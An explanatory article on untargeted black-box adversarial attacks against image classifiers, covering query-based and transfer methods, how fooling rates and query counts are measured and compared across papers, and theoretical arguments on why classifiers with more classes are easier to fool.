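# Untargeted black-box attacks on image classifiers: the effect of many classes and the comparison of query counts

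## What an untargeted black-box attack is

An untargeted black-box attack changes an image slightly so that an image classifier gives it a wrong label. "Black-box" means that the attacker cannot look inside the classifier and must find the change using only its answers. "Untargeted" means that any wrong label counts as success, so a picture of a cat could be labelled a fox, a kettle or a lorry. The change is usually so small that a person still sees a cat.

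Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes such attacks as evasion because the attacker alters the input to a trained model, not its training. Researchers described evasion attacks on spam filters in 2004, before modern image classifiers existed. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks.

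### Scores, labels and the two goals

To a classifier, an image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 of them. The classifier f turns this list into K scores, one for each class it knows, and the class with the highest score is the label. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, write this as

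f: [0,1]^d → ℝ^K, label(x) = argmax_k f_k(x).

The scores can be the network's raw outputs (logits) or probabilities that sum to 1. The softmax function, which is usually used to convert logits to probabilities, keeps their order, so the label is the same either way.

The classifier under attack is the victim model. Take an image x with the correct class y, which the victim model labels correctly, and let the attacker add a perturbation δ. The two possible goals are:

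- untargeted: argmax_k f_k(x + δ) ≠ y
- targeted: argmax_k f_k(x + δ) = t, for one wrong class t that the attacker chose in advance

In both cases δ must stay within a size limit, and x + δ must remain a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1. Experimenters normally leave out images that the victim model already gets wrong. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, found that evaluations start from correctly labelled images and assume that the perturbation doesn't change the true class.

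Every successful targeted attack also achieves the untargeted goal, but an untargeted success can miss a particular target. If the attacker wants an altered cat image to be labelled "dog" and the classifier labels it "fox", the attack succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one. With K classes there are K − 1 targeted goals, and reaching any one of them satisfies the untargeted goal.

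### The perturbation limit

The limit on the size of δ is written ε. Its meaning depends on the norm, that is, on the way of measuring size. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of black-box attacks, name two norms as the most common:

- ℓ∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|, the largest change to any single pixel value
- ℓ2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images

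An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every value in the image by at most ε. An ℓ2 limit applies to the perturbation as a whole, so the attacker can change many values slightly or a few values a lot. If all 268,203 values of the image above move by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of (8/255) × √268,203, or about 16.2. An ℓ2 limit of that size would also let the attacker change about 264 values from 0 to 1, which an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rules out. Results under the two norms are therefore not interchangeable.

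Papers also differ in the scale they use for pixels. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most of the mathematics uses the range from 0 to 1. Dividing by 255 converts the first scale to the second, so a limit of 8 becomes 8/255, about 0.031, and a limit of 16 becomes 16/255, about 0.063. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) uses 8/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Black-box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019) uses 0.03125 on ImageNet, which is practically the same limit (7.97 on the larger scale). A higher limit can only help the attacker, since every perturbation that fits within 8/255 also fits within 16/255.

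### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the victim model's architecture and weights and can calculate exactly how each pixel value affects each score. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send an image to the model and read the answer. Each image sent and the answer to it count as one query.

How an attack works depends heavily on what the classifier returns for each query. A score-based attack uses the scores of all K classes. A decision-based attack, also called label-only, uses only the top label. Many commercial services fall in between, returning scores for a few top classes. When Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked Google's Cloud Vision service in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, the service returned scores for at most ten of several thousand classes.

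The same team measured how limiting the attacker's information affects targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier, Inception-V3, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. When the attacker saw all class probabilities, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% of the attacks succeeded. When the attacker saw only the top label and its probability, the median rose to 49,624 queries. With the label alone, it was 2.7 million, and 90% of the attacks succeeded. At the time, another service, Clarifai, charged about $2,400 for a million queries.

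Label-only attacks need far fewer queries than they did in 2018, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts their typical upper range at tens of thousands. Extra information does not always produce a better attack in practice. In 2023 Suya and colleagues built a targeted attack that used the top label's score, and a label-only method mostly beat it. Still, score-based attacks generally do better. In *Mitigating Black-box Score-based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) describe them as typically more successful and needing fewer queries.

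The two kinds of attack also tend to work in opposite directions. Zheng and colleagues explain that a score-based attack starts from the correctly labelled image and searches for a change within the limit ε that gives it a wrong label. A decision-based attack commonly starts from an image that the victim model already misclassifies, then moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

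### The margin loss

A score-based attacker needs a single number that shows how close the victim model is to an error. The usual choice is the margin loss, the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x).

The label is correct while m is positive. Once m falls below zero, another class has the top score and the untargeted attack has succeeded.

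For example, a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox might give a photograph of a cat the scores 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0. The highest-scoring wrong class is dog, so the margin is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. After a perturbation, the scores are 2.9, 2.4 and 3.1. Fox is now the highest-scoring wrong class, so the margin is 2.9 − 3.1 = −0.2 and the classifier labels the image "fox". The same perturbation would fail in an attack with dog as its target, because dog has the lowest score of the three.

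A weaker perturbation might have given scores of 3.4, 2.6 and 2.2. The label would still be "cat", so a label-only attacker would learn only that the attempt failed. A score-based attacker would see the margin drop from 1.5 to 0.8 and know the change went in a useful direction.

In the example, the highest-scoring wrong class changed from dog to fox during the attack, and the formula adjusted automatically. Some attacks use a simpler loss, the probability of the correct class alone, which falls whichever other class gains. Tariolle and Yger attribute a good part of the wasted queries in such attacks to this difference.

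### Estimating a gradient from scores

A white-box attacker lowers the margin by following its gradient, the list of d numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each pixel value. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from queries. The obvious method is to nudge every pixel value up and down in turn, but for a 299 × 299 colour image this takes 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries, and that buys a single gradient. Ilyas and colleagues used natural evolution strategies (NES) instead, which nudges all the values at once in random patterns. The attacker draws m patterns u_1, …, u_m, each filled with independent values from a normal distribution, and queries the image twice per pattern, once with a little of the pattern added and once with the same amount subtracted. For a loss L the estimate is

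g = (1 / 2mσ) Σ_i [L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i)] u_i,

where σ is the small size of the nudge. When σ is small, the bracket is close to 2σ times the overlap between the pattern u_i and the true gradient. Patterns that raise the loss therefore enter the sum with a plus sign and patterns that lower it with a minus sign, and over many patterns the average comes out along the true gradient. The attacker then moves every pixel value by a fixed step against the sign of g, clips the result so that it stays within ε of the original, and repeats the procedure from the new image.

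Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001, the step size to 0.01 and the sample to 50 points (25 patterns and their mirror images). At 50 queries a step, their median of 11,550 queries corresponds to 231 steps. An estimate from 50 points in 268,203 dimensions is very rough, but it only has to be right on average. Much of the later work on saving queries is about choosing better patterns than pure noise.

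Some score-based attacks do not use a gradient. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues changes a randomly placed square of the image, queries the result, and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen. Both approaches rely on accurate scores. Javeri and colleagues exploit this in a defence that slightly alters the returned probabilities so that the top label stays the same but the estimated gradient points the attacker in the wrong direction.

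### Transfer from a surrogate model

An attacker can also prepare a perturbation without the victim model by using a surrogate model, a classifier for the same task that the attacker has full access to, such as one that anyone can download. The attacker uses the surrogate's exact gradient to find a perturbation within the limit that makes the surrogate fail, then tries the altered image on the victim model. If the image fools the victim model too, the perturbation has transferred. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a pure transfer attack as one in which the attacker sends no queries to the victim model while making the perturbation. The usual explanation of transfer, which NIST reports from several studies, is that different models trained for the same task learn partly overlapping decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the predicted label changes.

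Transfer requires few queries but is unreliable. Suya and colleagues link its success to how closely the surrogate's boundaries resemble the victim model's, which the attacker may be unable to check. Huang and Zhang noted in 2019 that transfer alone did not reach very high success rates and was especially weak for targeted attacks. They also noted that a perturbation that fails to transfer can still be a good starting point for a score-based search. Attacks that combine the two, such as their own method, TREMBA, use the surrogate to choose which changes to query. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) does the same, using the surrogate's gradients as search directions.

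### The datasets

Most of the published experiments use classifiers trained on one of four collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes (K) | Wrong labels (K − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels | 10 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet | reduced ImageNet photographs, 64 × 64 pixels | 200 | 199 |
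| ImageNet | colour photographs, often cropped to 224 × 224 or 299 × 299 pixels | 1,000 | 999 |

The datasets differ in more than their number of classes. An MNIST image has 784 values, while an ImageNet image has well over 100,000, so an attacker on ImageNet has many more values to alter and a much larger space to search. Perturbation limits also vary. Huang and Zhang allow 0.2 on MNIST, more than six times their limit on ImageNet. If an attack does better on ImageNet than on MNIST, the number of classes is only one possible reason.

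The definitions leave open why the untargeted goal is easier when K is large. An attacker on ImageNet can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, compared with 9 on CIFAR-10. But the extra labels help only if a perturbation of size ε can reach some of them, and the number of labels alone doesn't determine whether it can.

The other question is whether published query counts can be compared, such as an average of a few hundred queries in one paper and a few dozen in another. A count depends on the norm and the limit, on what the victim model returns, on whether the attacker had a surrogate model, and on how the experimenters treated failed attacks when averaging. When Suya and colleagues added surrogate models to an attack that a rival paper claimed to have beaten, the claim no longer held. Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark because thorough comparisons were missing. For transfer attacks,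 Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, still found no standard framework for evaluation.

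## How fooling rates and query counts are measured

Papers on black-box attacks usually report a fooling rate and a query count, such as "99%, 8 queries". The fooling rate is the share of tested images on which the attack succeeded, and the query count is an average per image. Both numbers depend on how the experimenters set up the test.

Mahmood and colleagues (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, set out the fooling rate as a formula. Slightly simplified, it is

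s = |{(x, y) ∈ X : label(x + δ) ≠ y, ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, q(x) ≤ q\*}| / |X|.

X is the set of tested images that the victim model labels correctly, and y is the correct class of image x. The attack finds the perturbation δ after q(x) queries, and q\* is the query limit. An image counts as a success only if the model mislabels the perturbed image, δ is within ε, and the attack finishes within q\* queries.

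Not every paper applies all three conditions. On the ImageNet classifier Inception-V3, Square Attack's published fooling rate is 92.2%, and that of ZO-ADMM, another score-based attack, is 100%. Square Attack had to stay within ε, while Mahmood and colleagues class ZO-ADMM's figure as having no fixed perturbation limit, so the higher rate doesn't show that ZO-ADMM is the stronger attack.

### Which images count

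An untargeted attack needs no queries to succeed on an image that the victim model already mislabels. The ResNet-50 classifier that Zheng and colleagues used labels 76.13% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 240 mislabelled ones. Suppose an attack fools the model on 60% of the other 760 and takes 100 queries for each success. The correct fooling rate is 60%, with an average of 100 queries. If the experimenters keep the 240 and count each as a success with zero queries, they have 456 + 240 = 696 successes, which raises the fooling rate to 69.6% and lowers the average to 66 queries.

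The distortion is larger for adversarially trained models, which learn from adversarial examples to resist them and often become less accurate on unmodified images. One such ResNet-50 in the same benchmark labels only 54.53% of the images correctly, so almost half of a random sample would count as successful attacks before any image was changed.

It is worth checking that a paper has dropped the images its model already misclassifies. Zheng and colleagues plot the queries per image for score-based attacks on 1,000 images, and enter zero wherever an attack "failed to be initialized". Since a score-based attack starts from a correctly labelled image, these are probably images the model had already misclassified. The zeros are harmless in a plot but would lower an average.

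On a commercial service there may be no agreed correct label. When Huang and Zhang attacked Google Cloud Vision, they counted any change of the top label as a success. They used only 10 images because of the cost, and TREMBA fooled the service on 9 of them with an average of 8 queries. With so few images, a 95% confidence interval for the fooling rate runs from about 60% to 98%.

Results vary much less with larger samples. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with one photograph per class, and found that fooling rates and average query counts changed little between sets. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* tests GFCS, the attack it introduces, on 2,000 correctly labelled photographs per victim model.

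### The perturbation limit and the query limit

A larger ε improves every attack's results. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the Parsimonious Attack, a score-based method without a surrogate model, succeeded on 27% of images at ε = 1/255 and on all of them at ε = 32/255.

An attack's query count can change even when its fooling rate doesn't. Huang and Zhang report that TREMBA fooled 100% of the images on the classifier VGG19 both when the perturbation limit ε was 0.03125 and when it was 0.05, but the higher limit cut the average number of queries from 88 to 8. A reader who saw only the fooling rates and query counts would think the second result came from a far better attack.

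Query limits vary even more than perturbation limits. Huang and Zhang allowed 500 queries per image on Google's service and 50,000 in their other experiments. Zheng and colleagues allowed 10,000 for untargeted attacks. They raised the limit to 100,000 for targeted attacks because most of those would not have fooled any image within 10,000.

Raising the query limit can increase both the fooling rate and the average query count. If an attack first fools the classifier on an image at query 30,000, that image counts as a failure under a limit of 10,000 and as a 30,000-query success under a limit of 50,000. The limit also changes how some attacks search. Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule that depends on the total budget, as Tariolle and Yger point out, so a run set up for 10,000 queries doesn't show exactly how the attack would perform with a limit of 1,000.

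Even specialists misread these conditions. The survey by Mahmood and colleagues lists TREMBA as having no query limit, although Huang and Zhang state theirs.

### What counts as one query

It can be unclear which queries to count at the start of an attack. TREMBA begins with a perturbation from its generator, and if that fools the victim model, Huang and Zhang count one query. Another paper might also count the query on the unaltered image that gives the attacker the starting scores. A difference of one query is negligible when the average is 5,000, but it is an eighth of the total when the average is 8.

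Iterations are a different unit from queries. SimBA, a simple score-based attack, takes one direction per iteration and tries a small step forwards along it. If that doesn't help, it tries the same step backwards, so each iteration uses one or two queries. Tariolle and Yger found an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration. They note that their limits are in iterations, so with a limit of 10,000, SimBA could send about 14,000 to 15,000 queries, while Square Attack, which uses one query per iteration, could send 10,000.

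The gap is much wider for gradient estimation. The NES attack in the previous section uses 50 queries per iteration, so 100 iterations require 5,000 queries.

The word "query" can also refer to steps that don't involve the victim model. When Zheng and colleagues discuss the "query number budget" of transfer attacks, they mean iterations on the surrogate model. The attacker can run any number of these without the victim model's owner noticing.

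### Work outside the query count

TREMBA needs a trained generator before the first query. Huang and Zhang trained the generator on 49,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and tested the attack on the other 1,000. Training uses only surrogate models, so it adds nothing to the query count. For targeted attacks, the attacker has to train a separate generator for each target class, which the GFCS paper lists as a drawback.

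Preparing an attack can also involve querying the victim model. LeBA, an attack compared with GFCS, adjusts its surrogate model to match the victim model's outputs. In the GFCS experiments, LeBA first ran in training mode on 1,000 separate images and then attacked the 2,000 test images. The published median query count covers only the test images.

Preparation queries matter more when the attacker wants to alter fewer images. If preparation takes 20,000 queries, it adds 20 queries per image for 1,000 images and 2,000 per image for ten.

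Evaluations usually omit computing time too, though Suya and colleagues argue that they should include it. Papers on transfer attacks commonly give each attack the same number of iterations, but an iteration can take much longer in one attack than in another. A real attacker is more likely to have a deadline than an iteration limit. When the team gave attacks equal time instead, some ran for more iterations and reached higher success rates.

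### Averages and failed attacks

The simplest average is the mean over successes, which is the total number of queries used in successful attacks divided by the number of images successfully attacked. It excludes failed attacks, however many queries they used. A method that fails on every difficult image can therefore have a very low mean.

The failure-adjusted mean charges each failed image the full query limit. If s is the fooling rate and q̄ the mean over successes, it is

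s · q̄ + (1 − s) · q\*.

Tariolle and Yger use this measure and call it the "censored mean". It is the average number of queries the attacker makes per tested image, provided they don't give up early.

The adjusted mean, which counts each failure as using the full query limit, can depend heavily on that limit. Suppose a hypothetical attack succeeds on 95% of images, with an average of 60 queries per success, and every success comes before query 500. Its adjusted mean is 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 500 = 82 with a limit of 500, and 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 557 with a limit of 10,000.

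| Attack | Fooling rate | Mean over successes | Failure-adjusted mean, limit 500 | Failure-adjusted mean, limit 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| B | 95% | 60 | 82 | 557 |

B looks almost twice as good as A with the lower limit, but nearly four times as bad with the higher one. The ranking changes at a limit of 1,860 queries. B fools the same images with the same queries in both cases, and the only difference is how long the attacker keeps trying on the 5% of images where B never works.

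An attacker who knew this would stop B at query 500 and use A on the remaining images. B then uses 82 queries per image on average and A adds at most 0.05 × 500 = 25, so the combination fools every image with an average of at most 107 queries, fewer than A needs alone. The figure of 557 therefore understates how useful B is, and the figure of 60 leaves out its failures.

To handle failures, Tariolle and Yger also report a paired mean over only the images on which both versions of an attack succeed. This compares speed fairly but leaves out any image on which only one version succeeds. Zheng and colleagues compare how well different victim models resist attack by dividing the average number of queries by the fooling rate. If that average covers only successes, B scores 60 / 0.95 = 63, so failing on one image in twenty raises its score only slightly.

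### TREMBA's formula

Huang and Zhang wanted to compare attacks with different fooling rates, and adjusted each attack's average as follows:

adjusted average of attack i = [(max s − s_i) · q\* + s_i · q_i] / max s.

- s_i is the fooling rate of attack i.
- q_i is its mean over successes.
- q\* is the query limit, usually 50,000.
- max s is the highest fooling rate of any attack in the same comparison.

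The formula applies the full query limit only to the gap between an attack's fooling rate and the best one. The best attack's own failures therefore add nothing, and its adjusted average is its mean over successes. If the best attack fools every image, max s is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary failure-adjusted mean.

In the invented example with a limit of 10,000, B's adjusted average is 557 when A is in the comparison. If the experimenters leave A out, B becomes the best attack and its average drops to 60. An attack's published average can therefore depend on which other attacks are in the comparison.

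Within one table, the formula ranks attacks in the same order as the failure-adjusted mean. Writing F_i for the failure-adjusted mean of attack i, the formula is equal to

[F_i − (1 − max s) · q\*] / max s,

and everything here except F_i is the same for all the attacks. The order is safe, but the ratios between the attacks are not.

How failures are counted matters most when even the best attack often fails. On an ImageNet classifier with strong defences, the most successful version of TREMBA fooled 50.41% of the images, with a published average of 4,771 queries. AutoZOOM, an older attack, fooled 38.75%, with an average of 14,605. If every failure counts as 50,000 queries, the averages rise to roughly 27,200 and 32,200. TREMBA's average is still lower, but by about 15% instead of 67%.

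### Medians and long tails

Suppose an attack on ten images succeeds after 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 40 and 900 queries and fails on the last image. Over the successes, the median is 6 queries and the mean is about 109. Seven of the nine successes took fewer than ten queries, but the one that took 900 raises the mean far above that. If the failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the query limit, the failure-adjusted mean is about 1,098, and the failed image accounts for about 91% of it.

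In real attacks, query counts often have a long tail, with many quick successes and some very slow ones. Zheng and colleagues found that some images resisted every attack they tried or took a great many queries. Their plots suggest that these images lie far from the victim model's decision boundaries, while easy images lie close to the boundaries of several classes.

*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* reports medians and fooling rates, with a standard error for each median. It gives no means, which it describes as inappropriate for long-tailed query counts. Huang and Zhang also warn that a heavy tail can make averages misleading, but they still report averages and add curves to show the detail.

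The median does not reflect how many queries the slower half of the images need. If the 900 in the example became 9,000, the median would still be 6. A median over successes also leaves out failures, and it can rise when an attack improves, because newly fooled images tend to need more queries. It is safer to take the median over all tested images and count each failure as needing more queries than any success. In the example this gives 6.5. If the attack fails on more than half of the images, this median is undefined.

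### The curve of fooling rate against queries

The most complete summary is a curve of S(q), the share of tested images on which the attack has fooled the classifier within q queries. S(500) is the fooling rate after 500 queries, and the value of q at which the curve reaches 50% is the median query count over all tested images. If the curve rises steeply at first and then slowly, the query counts have a long tail.

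The failure-adjusted mean can be read from the curve as well. For a limit L, it is the area between the curve and the 100% line:

[1 − S(0)] + [1 − S(1)] + … + [1 − S(L − 1)].

An image that takes 60 queries is in this gap for 60 steps, so it adds 60 to the total before averaging, while a failed image is in the gap for all L steps and adds L. Readers can therefore use the curve to calculate the average for a lower limit, except for attacks such as Square Attack, whose schedule depends on the limit.

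The curves of attacks A and B must cross. B fools more images at first, which gives it a lower average with a limit of 500, but A has fooled more by query 500. The better attack therefore depends on how many queries the attacker can make, and no single average can show which is better. Tariolle and Yger use the fooling rate at equal budgets as their main measure and treat the averages as secondary.

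### Checking whether two counts are comparable

Some differences between papers are easy to correct. For example, a reader can calculate the failure-adjusted mean query count from the fooling rate, the mean query count over successful attacks and the query limit. But correcting for a different ε or victim model requires running the attacks again.

Query counts still depend on each attack's settings. In the GFCS paper, making the steps of a rival attack, SimBA-ODS, ten times larger cut its median against the classifier VGG-16 from 117 queries to 15. A comparison with a badly tuned attack is therefore weak evidence of how many queries that attack needs.

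Before comparing two published counts, check the following:

- **Goal and victim model:** both attacks are untargeted and attack the same trained classifier.
- **Images:** both tests leave out images that the classifier already mislabels, and use several hundred images or more.
- **Perturbation:** the norm and ε are the same, on the same pixel scale.
- **Queries:** the query limit is the same, and both papers count queries, not iterations.
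- **Attacker's resources:** both attackers see the same scores or labels and have similar surrogate models, training data and preparation.
- **Average:** both papers use the same kind of average and treat failures in the same way. Means over successes are comparable only if both attacks fool nearly all the images.
- **Tuning:** the experimenters adjusted the settings of both attacks with similar care.

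## Why more classes make untargeted attacks easier

Two short arguments show that extra classes in an already trained classifier can only help an untargeted attacker. They don't cover classifiers trained from scratch on more classes, as in a comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The main evidence for that case is a theorem about how robust any classifier can be, and three experiments that vary the number of classes between 2 and 10.

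### The minimum over wrong classes

Let r_t(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the victim model give image x the wrong label t, and let r(x) be the size of the smallest one that produces any wrong label. If y is the correct class, then

r(x) = min_{t≠y} r_t(x).

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any of the K − 1 wrong labels, so the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of the K − 1 targeted ones. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, use this minimum to extend their analysis from pairs of classes to classifiers with many classes.

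Adding a class can lower the size of the smallest untargeted perturbation but cannot raise it, provided the perturbations needed to reach the other classes stay the same. Suppose a cat image needs a perturbation of size 3 to be classified as "dog", 2 as "fox" and 9 as "lorry". The smallest untargeted perturbation has size 2. Adding a class "lynx" that needs a perturbation of size 1.5 lowers the minimum to 1.5. Adding "teapot" instead, which needs a perturbation of size 12, leaves the minimum at 2.

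How much easier extra classes make an untargeted attack depends on whether those classes are within reach on different images or on the same ones. Suppose each wrong class can be reached within the perturbation limit on 1% of images. If the classes were independent, at least one wrong class would be within reach on 1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.6% of images with 9 wrong classes, and on 99.996% with 999. If every wrong class were within reach on the same 1% of images, the figure would stay at 1% however many classes there were. Real classifiers fall somewhere between these two cases, since many ImageNet classes resemble each other.

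The last layer of an ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-50 compares features calculated from the image with a weight vector for each class. If the weight vectors have similar lengths, the class whose vector makes the smallest angle with the features gets the highest score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) measured these angles in a ResNet-50. The angle to the correct class averaged 66.8°, while the angles to wrong classes clustered around 90°, with a standard deviation of 3°. As a rough estimate, if the wrong-class angles were independent draws from a normal distribution, the closest of 9 wrong classes would be at about 85.5° on average and the closest of 999 at about 80.2°. The gap the attacker must close would therefore shrink from about 19° to about 13°, a modest advantage for a roughly hundredfold increase in wrong classes.

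### Merging classes in a fixed classifier

The second argument goes the other way, from many classes to few. If we rename both "dog" and "fox" to "canine" in a trained classifier without changing anything else, the boundary between dogs and foxes disappears and every other boundary stays where it was. Any perturbation that changes the merged label also changes the original label. So on images that the original classifier labels correctly, an untargeted attack never needs a larger perturbation against the original classifier than against the merged one.

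The same argument applies to query counts. An attacker who sees "dog" or "fox" can treat both as "canine", and can therefore run any attack designed for the merged version on the original. The attack will succeed at the same query or earlier. A particular attack program may still need more queries on the original if it uses the extra labels badly.

This argument applies when merging classes only relabels the top prediction, but not when it adds their probabilities, because that moves the decision boundaries. Suppose a classifier gives probabilities of 0.4 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.3 for fox, and dog and fox are merged into "canine". Relabeling leaves the prediction as "cat", while adding the probabilities changes it to "canine", with 0.6.

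Some classifiers can also gain classes without retraining. A zero-shot classifier such as CLIP compares an image with a list of written labels supplied by the user and scores each label separately. Adding a label leaves the existing scores unchanged, so the set of images assigned to any existing label can shrink but not grow. If the classifier still labels an image correctly with the longer list, the minimum argument applies exactly, and an untargeted attack on that image never needs a larger perturbation than before.

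### Why retraining changes the question

Training an ordinary network on an extra class can change all its weights, and therefore the distances to all the other classes. For a network trained only on cats and dogs, the smallest perturbation that turns a certain cat image into "dog" might have size 3. After retraining with foxes as a third class, the smallest perturbation might have size 5 for "dog" and 4 for "fox". The minimum over all targets has then risen from 3 to 4, even though there are now two targets instead of one.

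*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) describes two conflicting expectations about how the number of classes affects robustness. A task with fewer classes is easier to learn, which might make the classifier more robust. But finer labels give the network more information about each training image, which might also make it more robust.

Published results on different datasets cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes, K, because the datasets also differ in other ways. One approach is to look for results that hold for every classifier, regardless of how it is trained.

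### A limit on the robustness of any classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved such a result. They make no assumptions about the classifier, but strong ones about the images. They suppose that a generator g produces every image from a list of d random numbers z, called the latent vector, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The generator must also be smooth, so that a small change in z causes only a limited change in the image:

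‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖₂).

The function ω is called the modulus of continuity. In the simplest case, ω(t) = t, so two latent vectors at distance 1 produce images at most 1 apart.

Let r be the size of the smallest change from one generated image to another that has a different label. If p_i is the share of images that the classifier puts in class i, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then Theorem 1 gives

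P(r ≤ η) ≥ Σ_i [Φ(a_i + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(a_i)], with a_i = Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i).

With K equally common classes and the identity as modulus, this becomes

P(r ≤ η) ≥ 1 − K[1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + η)].

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. On a plane, a circle has the shortest boundary of any shape with a given area. For normally distributed points, the corresponding shape is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut. If a set contains a share Φ(a) of the points, then the set and everything within distance η of it together contain at least a share Φ(a + η), and a half-space reaches this minimum.

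With ten equally common classes, the latent vectors outside class 1 make up 90% of the total, so a = Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Expanding this set by a distance of 1 in every direction makes it cover at least Φ(2.28) = 98.87% of all latent vectors. At most 1.13% are therefore in class 1 and more than 1 away from every other class. The same bound holds for each of the other nine classes, so at most 11.3% of all latent vectors are more than 1 away from a different label, and at least 88.7% are within that distance.

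| Classes (K) | Share of images in each class | Deeper than 1 inside each class, at most | Total over all classes, at most | Images within distance 1 of another label, at least | Median distance, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 15.9% | 31.7% | 68% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.13% | 11.3% | 89% | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.017% | 3.5% | 97% | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0022% | 2.2% | 98% | 0.20 |

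Setting the probability to one half gives the median bound, Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2K)) − Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K). As the number of classes K grows, the bound falls quickly at first and then very slowly. Going from 2 to 10 classes lowers it by 0.31, and going from 10 to 1,000 lowers it by only another 0.16. With a million classes it would still be 0.14. Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar result for the average distance and note that it declines only logarithmically in K.

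A latent vector with 100 entries has a typical length of about 10. The median bound is 6.7% of that length for 2 classes and 2.0% for 1,000. With 10,000 entries, the typical length is 100 and both percentages are ten times smaller. In this model, the number of latent dimensions can affect the percentage more than the number of classes does.

The balance between classes also matters. If one of 1,000 classes covers 99% of images and the other 999 share the rest, the theorem guarantees only that about 9% of images lie within distance 1 of another label, compared with 68% for two equal classes.

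### How much the theorem explains

With two equal classes, a classifier can reach the bound by making one flat cut through the middle of the latent space, which puts exactly 68% of its images within distance 1 of the boundary. No classifier can reach the bound with three or more equal classes, because every class would have to be a half-space, and three half-spaces can't fill the space without overlapping. The true figures for many classes are therefore somewhat worse for the defender than those in the table.

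The theorem sets an upper limit on robustness, but an actual classifier can be much less robust. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a two-class classifier that divides the latent space like a checkerboard. With 100 dimensions, at least 99% of its images lie within a distance of 0.05 of the other label, compared with 4% for the flat cut. Both classifiers have two classes, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the boundaries.

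The perturbations they measured on real networks were also far below the limit. They trained a generator with 100 latent dimensions on CIFAR-10 and calculated that, for a quarter of images, a perturbation of at most 10% of the typical image size must change the label. A perturbation of 0.023% was enough on a standard VGG network, and 0.20% on an adversarially trained one. Because the limit is at least 50 times higher than these values, lowering it by moving to 1,000 classes wouldn't by itself make such networks easier to attack. All these measurements used ten classes, so they also don't test the effect of K.

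Much of the gap comes from translating latent distances into image distances. In the latent space, the limit was 1.6% of the typical length and the networks achieved 0.25% to 0.36%, so the limit was only four to six times what they achieved. The team considers its estimate of the generator's smoothness conservative, so the true limit for images may be lower.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) questions whether natural images satisfy the assumptions, and presents evidence that each class of them is concentrated in a small part of image space. It concludes that theorems relying on the spread of probability cannot settle whether adversarial examples are unavoidable. The 2018 theorem allows for separate clusters of images, but only by letting ω jump. If a tiny step in the latent space can move the generator's output across a wide gap between clusters,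 the bound on the image distance must include that gap, and the theorem may no longer guarantee a small perturbation.

The result also concerns changes of label, whether or not they are mistakes, so it applies equally to a perfect classifier or a person sorting the images. If the true class stays the same under a small perturbation, one of the two labels must be wrong, and the perturbation yields an adversarial example. If the true class changes too, the new label may be correct. Fawzi and colleagues accept that the result applies to people. They reason that if people are robust to small perturbations, smooth generators with many latent dimensions can't accurately model natural images.

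### Bounds that weaken as classes are added

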